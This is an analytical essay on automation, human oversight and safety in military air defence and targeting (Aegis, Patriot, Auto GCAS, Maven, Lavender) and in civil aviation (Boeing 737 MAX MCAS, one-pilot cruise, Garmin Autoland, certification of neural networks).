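Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Ding's account supports a weaker claim, that Aegis supplied the right altitude and the crew had to interpret it. If they misread the data or looked at the wrong aircraft, they weren't rejecting the system's output, and training them to trust it more would not have helped.

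Fogarty's inquiry found little fault with Aegis, but the defence secretary still ordered changes to its displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. By Ding's count, the official investigation's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. Congress's auditors, who had been examining how the Navy tested Aegis, reported three weeks after the shootdown that crews in sea trials could often guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. The auditors had done their interviews before the shootdown, so their criticism was not a product of hindsight.

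### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

People trusted the US Army's Patriot air defence system when it was wrong. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

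The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the defence secretary, published a short summary of its Patriot review and kept the full report classified. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

The board named three failings behind the shootings. The electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries had weak links to other radars and could be very isolated. Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", with crews "trained to trust the system's software". The board thought this suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were about 41,000 friendly flights and only nine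 enemy missiles.

Crews could sensibly trust the same software in a war with many missiles but not in one with few. Suppose it recognises every missile but mistakes one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise nine correct alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be wrong.

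The Patriot missile system shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly flights, but these shootdowns made up 18% of its engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18% rate unacceptable.

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how a precaution led to the loss of the F-18. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. Radar interference then caused the software to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found the F-18.

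In this case the software generated a false target, and the officer either didn't know or forgot what his order would do. An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Army had made the important choices earlier. Patriot's automatic mode used logic adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly jets. The mode gave operators few chances to intervene. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automated air defence, and he argued in vain against using Patriot this way. Twelve years later, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The Army also reduced crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. In a briefing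 reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to track other air traffic.

The military needed speed because people can't manage the details of intercepting a ballistic missile in the time available. The mistake was to use a mode designed for that job in airspace full of friendly aircraft, with crews who couldn't tell when it was wrong. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. An Army general described the operators' job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that more control is enough, because people are bad at staying alert when a machine rarely requires them to act.

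After a Patriot battery shot down an F-18, the Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile could have struck before permission came, but Iraq happened not to fire any more. The Army later taught crews to question the software's identifications and added checks on firing decisions, though Hawley found that it had not substantially lengthened training.

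### A system that takes the controls to save the pilot

Some automation works better without human approval. Pilots sometimes fly undamaged fighters into the ground because they have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or fixated on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to such crashes. The laboratory's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16s since 2014, takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up.

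The software repeatedly compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. It also calculates whether an automatic recovery, in which the jet rolls its wings level and pulls up hard, would still clear the ground. It starts the recovery just before it would be too late to clear the ground.

A jet flying at 600 mph in a 30-degree dive loses 440 feet of height a second. If it pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it needs roughly 800 feet to level off, ignoring the time it takes to roll. The software does nothing at 5,000 feet above the ground, where the jet has more than nine seconds before it must pull up, but takes over at 1,000 feet, where it has less than half a second.

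Auto GCAS also avoids needless interventions by waiting until the last moment. Fighter pilots dive at targets and fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that interfered with their attacks. An alert pilot will normally have pulled up by then, so the software should rarely act unless the pilot isn't going to. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override it. Popular Science described two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over. In one case it engaged at about 2,600 feet.

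Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credited the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by November 2024. This is the highest published count, though there may have been more saves since. The research laboratory gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain. These counts leave out equipped jets that still hit the ground and unnecessary pull-ups by the software, so they can't confirm the 98% figure. But an unconscious pilot in a diving jet has almost no other way to survive, so each save is strong evidence that the system works.

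Auto GCAS, like Patriot, acts faster than any human supervisor can. Its task is much easier, because terrain stays where it was mapped and no one is trying to deceive the system. Engineers can also test the software against the same hill as often as they like. A needless pull-up usually just makes the pilot miss an attack run, while a needless missile launch can kill a crew. Humans oversee Auto GCAS mainly before the flight, when testers decide whether the software is fit to take over.

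Military and safety motives also align here, since the Air Force wants its pilots and jets to return. Adoption was still slow. In 2001, 13 years before the system entered service, a test pilot and a photographer from Edwards Air Force Base died when their F-16 hit the ground. An officer quoted by the base said the system could have saved them.

### How Maven moves a target towards approval

The Maven Smart System supports target selection, a much broader task than avoiding terrain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 because of employee protests, and Palantir took over.

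Before Maven, analysts gathered data from separate systems that often couldn't exchange it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said staff spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Maven puts the data on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven data from 179 sources in 2024, including drones, satellites and radars.

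Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher. An image-recognition model draws a box round it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. If a user marks it as a target, the software lists aircraft or artillery that could strike it and ranks them by measures such as time, distance and fuel. The user picks one and sends the request through the chain of command, then watches the result on the same screen. Staff once did this with eight or nine systems, copying details from one to the next.

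Maven therefore saves time partly by removing clerical work, which can also prevent copying errors. The yellow box and the ranking carry larger risks, because people may not look for a launcher the model missed or consider an option it ranked last. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, thick foliage and decoys hinder the recognition software, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert. Airwars doesn't say how this accuracy was measured, so the figure is hard to compare with others.

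Language models, added later, let users question the data in ordinary English and draft courses of action. Maven used Anthropic's Claude for this work, and the company's dispute with Hegseth did not immediately end its use. In March 2026, days after the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Airwars noted reports that US forces were still using Claude widely against Iran. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, admitted that the department had relied on a single AI vendor and couldn't easily start using another.

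### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corps developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff.

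Later accounts, including Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, repeat the comparison in different forms.

| Account | What 20 people did |
|---|---|
| Probasco | Matched the performance of a cell with over 2,000 staff |
| Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003 |
| Airwars, citing Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth | Exceeded the performance of the 2,000 |
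| Kahn and colleagues | Cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100 |

Cutting staff a hundredfold is not the same as cutting time a hundredfold. If 20 people produce as many targets per day as 2,000 once did, the commander saves many salaries but doesn't get each target any sooner.

The original comparison is also weaker than its fame suggests. It compares an exercise with a war fought about 20 years earlier, and computers and communications improved in other ways in between. At least 21 companies helped to build the system, and it's unclear how much of their work, or that of analysts elsewhere, the figure of 20 people leaves out. Probasco's team watched one development exercise and interviewed unnamed participants. She considered details of the system unsuitable for publication, and she gives no error rates with the comparison. A large reduction in staff is plausible, given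 how much copying Maven removed, but it's unknown whether the 20 people made as few mistakes as the 2,000.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets rejected as well as chosen. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If a second person had to check every decision, that would fall to 36 seconds. Many decisions could be easy, such as dismissing a farm lorry, but the average doesn't show whether the hard ones would get ten minutes. Airwars later reported the goal of 1,000 an hour as something the system could already do.

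### The war with Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, it used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Vision of Humanity cites Central Command's total of more than 13,000 targets struck by 9 April, which works out to about 300 a day after the first day.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote on 11 March that AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

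CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. The total is also a poor measure of decision time, because an air force can choose its opening targets months ahead and the number it hits depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within reach. The later weeks would be better evidence if Central Command published the time from detection to strike for each new target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the campaign was new in its scale and pace, since several armed forces already used AI for targeting.

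On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report, based on US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. An opinion article in Rudaw blames outdated data in Maven, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. Outdated data also wouldn't show that AI chose the target, because people can pick a target from an old record themselves.

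### Lavender

Israel's armed forces used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search for suspected members of Hamas. At one stage, it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's reviewers had only seconds for each review were probably wrong. Citing later journalism, they attribute its use to the level of confidence commanders chose to accept. The accounts may describe different units or stages of the war, and Israel has not published records that would resolve the discrepancy.

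The disagreement is more about who was responsible than whether anyone was. If reviewers had 20 seconds per name, the danger came from hurried checks, but if commanders set a low threshold, they accepted the errors in advance. An error rate of one in ten on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, unless someone caught the mistakes.

### How the buying of software leads to accidents

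Ding argues that such accidents often result from procurement. Many military programmes follow the "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and its users don't try it until near the end. If they find a display confusing, it is by then too expensive to change the design.

In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Its captain had put the steering system into a backup mode that let several stations take control, and the crew lost track of which station had it. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly wanted the mechanical controls back. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody responsible for the software was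 held to account.

Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which tests new versions with users as it develops them. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, Kessel Run's engineers fixed it within 12 hours, with help from the staff using it.

Ding presents his theory as an alternative to two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another will inevitably fail. The theory of high-reliability organisations holds that experienced crews and a good safety culture can prevent this. Ding argues that many of the faults were foreseeable and that the crews could not have fixed them. For instance, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars, as it did with the Tornado.

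Ding's evidence explains well how these accidents happened but can't show how often waterfall projects cause them. He studied four American cases in depth. Three were famous failures, and the one success, in Kabul, lasted only 17 days. Many waterfall systems may have worked for decades without anyone studying them. Ding also notes that a planning fault in Kabul would have done less harm than a fault in a weapon, and that constant updating may not suit nuclear command. A fairer test would compare accident rates across many waterfall and constantly updated programmes.

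If he is right, faster development can improve safety. Engineers updated Maven in 90-day cycles tied to exercises, and when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they worked with the developers to improve it. Hegseth's demand for operators' feedback within days could help similarly, provided someone records errors as well as usage.

Ding also identifies a commercial motive that slows such improvement. Established contractors have little reason to change because they profit from large waterfall programmes and know the Pentagon's requirements better than newcomers do. More competition could make software safer by reducing their dominance, even if it also leads some companies to rush.

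### Where decision support fits

CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) advises commanders on when to use these systems, based on whether a tool has a clear purpose, whether its training data support its conclusions, and what its users can and can't do with it. It also distinguishes predictions based on physics from predictions about people. Software can calculate where a shell will land, but it can't reliably learn what an enemy general will do next, because wars are few and the general may be trying to mislead it.

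They want commanders to decide in advance when and where a unit may use a tool, and to require operators to pass an exam if their work involves lethal force. Units would need regular recertification, and an officer in each would record errors, as safety officers already do for other mishaps.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco apply similar reasoning beyond targeting, to supplying artillery units with ammunition and planning a day's flights. Planning the flights takes 72 hours, so saving 18 minutes, as the software did in DASH-3, would cut that time by 0.4%. They expect larger gains from connecting data that squadrons now keep in their own spreadsheets. For example, a tool may find two F-35s and two pilots for a mission, but someone may still have to ask the squadron whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile.

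Software is well suited to questions about deliveries and pilot qualifications because staff can check its answers against facts. Mistakes in these tasks can still be dangerous, for example if they leave an artillery battery without shells. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that impressive software may lead commanders to cut the people and time needed for hard judgements. Their slogan, "20 do the work of 2,000", could encourage such cuts if commanders treat it as a staffing target.

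### What the military can't tell investigators

To record errors involving AI, a military has to know when its units used it. On 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that month that machine-learning software had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

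When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the strike, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets.

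Without a record, the military also can't show that Maven has prevented civilian deaths, as it might have by helping staff notice a school or a hospital. Officials have published the number of targets struck, the reduction in staff and the gain in speed, but not how often analysts reject the software's labels, how long they spend on each target or how many strikes on wrong targets began with a false detection.

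Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which decoys fooled the software would build more of them. But records can be useful even if they aren't public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Project Maven, already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence. The military could include that label in the file on each strike, along with the software version and the time the reviewer took. It could then let cleared inspectors compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not.

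## Civil aviation: cost, competition and certification

After an airliner crash, investigators usually recover the flight recorders and publish what the software and the crew did, so the civil record is much fuller than the military one. Manufacturers also can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified it. Civil aviation is therefore a good test of whether outside checks can limit the effects of commercial pressure.

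### From three crew members to two

In the mid-1970s the average airliner had more than 100 cockpit instruments and controls. Many also carried a flight engineer, who watched the engines, fuel and electrical supply while two pilots flew. NASA developed displays that combined the readings into a picture pilots could understand quickly, and manufacturers replaced most of the dials with screens. This "glass cockpit" had appeared earlier in military aircraft such as the F-111D.

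In older cockpits, if oil pressure fell in one engine, the flight engineer had to notice one needle moving among dozens. In a glass cockpit, a computer monitors all the readings and displays a message when one needs attention. This lets two pilots do the work of three, which saves the airline a salary on every flight. The main US pilots' union argued for a third crew member, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely.

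Airline travel became much safer over the following decades. Engines, training and collision warnings also improved, so this doesn't prove that removing the flight engineer was harmless, but it is hard to argue that it did great damage. The evidence from small aircraft is less reassuring. In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, reported on about 8,000 light aircraft and found that those with glass cockpits had a lower overall accident rate but a higher fatal accident rate. The board's chairman stressed the need for better training on these complex systems.

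JAPCC, the military research centre that published Ichaso's article, has argued that efficiency and competitiveness now seem to drive civil cockpit design much more than safety does. Its example is ALICIA, a project with 41 partners in 14 countries to build a cockpit for all weather conditions. But ALICIA was also meant to reduce pilots' workload and improve safety, so it doesn't show that efficiency had taken priority over safety. The Boeing 737 MAX is much stronger evidence of that.

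### How MCAS came about

Airbus put more efficient engines on its A320 and sold the result as the A320neo. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The size and position of the new engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

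The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and test records, and its description of the two crashes draws on the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports, so a possible political slant is less of a concern.

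Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator, which costs airlines money and takes pilots away from flying. In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, it agreed to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised all its options.

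In 2013 Boeing's managers rejected a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training for pilots. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact".

Boeing already had a warning about training in November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a wrongful MCAS activation in a simulator. He judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that it told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

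### One sensor

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause MCAS to act on a false reading, but Boeing kept the design.

If each sensor gave a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flights, relying on one sensor would cause about seven false MCAS activations a year in a fleet making 730,000 flights annually. If MCAS acted only when two sensors agreed, and they failed independently, both would be wrong on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. Ice or poor maintenance can affect both sensors, so the true gain would be smaller, but still very large.

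In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, but did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. The chief project engineer approved the change without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not learn that MCAS had become more powerful until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval with the request to the FAA.

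Every MAX was supposed to come with an alert that showed when the two sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing found the problem in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, realised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

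Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157.

Others besides Boeing also made mistakes. A Florida company had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the FAA later revoked its repair certificate. Investigators also rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic supplied as proof of his work. These failings help explain why the Lion Air aircraft had a bad sensor and why its last crew had so little warning. But Boeing had designed a system that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one bad sensor, and had left the response to pilots who had never heard of the system.

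After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody changed the software. It told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came within five months. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Inspectors on the manufacturer's payroll

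The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own engineers to check compliance on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft best, but their employer also decides their pay and promotion. When Boeing surveyed such engineers in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

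At least four of these engineers knew about the 10-second test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One agreed to the plan to play down MCAS as a new function. Another raised concerns in 2016 about false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, but his colleagues dismissed his concerns and he did not report them to the FAA.

Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with regulations, and the committee concluded that the regulations must be badly flawed. Its evidence also supports the more specific criticism that several people inside Boeing asked the right questions, but nobody had both the information and the independence to insist on an answer.

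FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much to industry. The FAA had also let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and which problem to deal with first, after Boeing argued that fitting one would be impractical and expensive.

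In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX return to service. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare the readings from both sensors and to act only once each time they showed the nose too high. The FAA now required pilots to train in a simulator.

### MCAS was not machine learning

Engineers wrote MCAS as a fixed control rule rather than training it on data, and it worked as programmed in both crashes. The accidents are therefore not evidence about whether neural networks are reliable.

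The 737 MAX crashes show how a safety argument can fail even when the software works as written. A learned system can also receive false data, and a company can overestimate how quickly a pilot will react. The 2016 change to MCAS resembles an update to a trained model, because the engineers changed what the system could do but relied on an analysis of the earlier version. Companies that sell AI could also describe a new function as a minor addition to avoid scrutiny.

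Learned software would make some of this harder to catch. The engineer who asked about the single sensor could see the weakness from the design, but a similar weakness would be much harder to find among the millions of numbers in a neural network.

### One pilot in the cruise

Some manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations, or eMCO. Single-pilot operations would go further, with only one pilot for the whole flight. Airbus worked on one-pilot cruise for its A350 with the airline Cathay Pacific, and the French manufacturer Dassault wanted to allow it on a business jet.

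The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that further systems could support a lone pilot. European rules already allow a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. Longer breaks in a proper bed might leave crews better rested. Airlines could also save money, because long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that crew can take turns sleeping. If a 12-hour flight needed two pilots instead of three, and a pilot cost $200 an hour, the airline would save $2,400, or $8 for each of 300 passengers.

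UBS analysts estimated in 2017 that airliners with no pilots could save the industry about $35 billion a year. That figure is often quoted in debates about smaller crews, although removing every pilot is a much bigger change. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for the European regulator EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no economic benefit from one-pilot cruise for now. They assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, so airlines would have to pay for new systems and training but could not extend a crew's working day. The stated aim of one-pilot cruise is to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but the business case depends on changing those limits as well.

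### What the second pilot does

The project behind the study surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier research and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. The researchers compared a normal crew with a lone pilot whose colleague slept for up to two and a half hours.

| What a second pilot does | What might replace it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Cameras, sensors or visits by cabin crew | Slower or less accurate than a colleague |
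| Catches mistakes | Automatic checks and self-checking | Software could cover some predictable tasks but not all |
| Shares the work after a failure | More automation, then waking the other pilot | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes |
| Takes over during a toilet break | No clear solution | Healthy pilots go about every two hours |

In an older experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. If cabin crew checked the cockpit every 15 minutes, they would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average, and might miss subtler problems. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

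Being alone in the cockpit also made pilots sleepy. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. In another test, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

A loss of cabin pressure would leave a sleeping pilot the least time to respond. At 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time, even if the aircraft started its descent automatically.

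Gaps in the evidence could favour either side. The researchers did not see grogginess affect how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but few crews took part, and in the engine-fire test the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The manufacturers also didn't give details of their planned systems, so nobody could assess how well those systems would replace a colleague. Rutten and colleagues concluded that it was not currently possible to demonstrate an equal level of safety. Under EASA's approach, that is enough to withhold approval, even though it doesn't prove that one-pilot cruise is dangerous.

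### The unions and EASA

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' unions, objects on grounds of workload, fatigue, incapacitation, security and errors that nobody catches. It argues that automation can help two pilots but can't replace one of them, and it doubts that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. Pilots' unions also have an interest in protecting jobs, which is a reason to check their claims. The study supports most of their claims about today's aircraft, but not the stronger claim that technology could never solve the problem.

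EASA has taken a middle position, requiring developers to improve cockpit technology and do more research before the feasibility of reduced-crew operations can be explored. AIN (2025) reported that the result was no surprise, because the agency's January 2025 safety plan had already made clear that cockpits would have to change. That month EASA also postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

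AFM (2025) reported that the pause followed strong union opposition and predicted that Airbus would continue its research. Union pressure may have mattered, but EASA had published safety reasons, and the delay came months before the final study. According to FLYER, the European pilots' association considers the idea stalled for now.

### Automatic landing in an emergency

Regulators have been much readier to approve automation that steps in when a pilot can't fly. Garmin Autoland, first certified in 2020, can land a small aircraft without help from anyone on board. A pilot or passenger can start it by pressing a button. It can also start by itself, for example after a prolonged automatic descent caused by low cabin pressure, as The Air Current explains. It then selects an airport, radios air traffic control and lands.

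In September 2026 the FAA and EASA approved Garmin's Autoland for the PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop, according to *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026). *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reported that by October more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system. But only one use in a real emergency had been recorded, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

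Garmin's Autoland system was first used in service on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (Sweeney and Ali, 2025) reported that the plane landed safely near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that neither pilot was incapacitated. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, they put on oxygen masks and chose to leave Autoland in control.

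One landing is encouraging but can't establish a success rate, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of landing safely once. The King Air's pilots could also have taken over if something had gone wrong. Autoland still has no recorded use in the emergency it was mainly built for, in which nobody on board can fly, so confidence in it has to come mostly from tests before certification.

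Regulators treat Autoland and one-pilot cruise differently in large part because they compare them with different alternatives. If the only pilot collapses and the passengers can't fly, almost everyone on board is likely to die. A system that lands safely nine times out of ten would save most of them. If the same system replaced a second pilot who would land safely 999 times in 1,000, it would raise the chance of a crash in that emergency from 0.1% to 10%. Garmin makes money by selling extra protection, so its commercial interest is compatible with passengers' safety, whereas airlines would save money on smaller crews by removing protection they already have.

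### Why learned software is hard to certify

Regulators usually approve critical software by tracing it to written requirements. For a fuel gauge, engineers might write that it must warn the crew when fuel falls below 1,000 kg. They then write and test code that does this. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercised every decision in the code.

A neural network that recognises runways doesn't fit this method. Nobody can write a complete rule for how every runway looks in rain, glare or snow, so the training pictures contain part of the requirement. The trained network consists largely of numbers that don't correspond to separate requirements. Testing every line of its code also proves little, because processing a single picture may run them all.

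Testing alone can't show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. Regulators generally want a catastrophic failure to happen less than once per billion flight hours, which is far longer than any one aircraft will fly. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

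EASA has proposed adding what it calls learning assurance. A company first defines the conditions in which its system may operate, such as daylight approaches to paved runways. It must show that its training and test data cover those conditions, and test the model on examples kept out of training. It then checks that small changes in the input don't cause large errors, and that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the trained model. The company must also show that users can understand the output well enough for their task.

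The requirements become stricter as a system takes on more authority. EASA distinguishes between software that assists a person, software that works with a person as a team, and more autonomous software. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals, which focused on the first two.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA says it wants to begin with lower-risk uses and build on existing safety rules. It also distinguishes a model that is fixed after training from one that keeps learning in service. A fixed model is easier to approve because the aircraft flies with the version the company tested. Retraining a model within minutes between flights, as Lockheed Martin did in Project Overwatch, would be very hard to reconcile with this approach. Neither regulator's plan yet offers a complete way to approve learned software whose failure could destroy an airliner.

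### Research that companies need in order to sell

Companies can't sell uncertified systems for use on airliners, so they have a commercial reason to fund assurance research. The Swiss firm Daedalean, which developed cameras and neural networks to guide aircraft, needed a method of approval before it could have much of a market. It worked with EASA from 2019 on how to show that such networks are safe, and later with the FAA on a network that helps to find the runway.

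Researchers have also developed ways to prove that small neural networks follow certain rules. One project replaced a very large table of collision-avoidance advice for uncrewed aircraft with 45 neural networks that needed far less memory. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University published a method that could check a rule for every input in a given range, instead of testing examples. One such rule might be that the network must not order a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers used the method to prove several rules and found a case in which one network broke its rule. The method becomes much harder to use as networks grow, so it can't simply be applied to a large language model.

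EASA's findings on one-pilot cruise also show that manufacturers need better ways to detect an ill or sleepy pilot, catch mistakes and help a waking pilot understand the situation. All three would improve human oversight, and a manufacturer that wants to sell aircraft with smaller crews now has a reason to fund their development. Public records don't show how much Airbus or anyone else has spent on this since the study.

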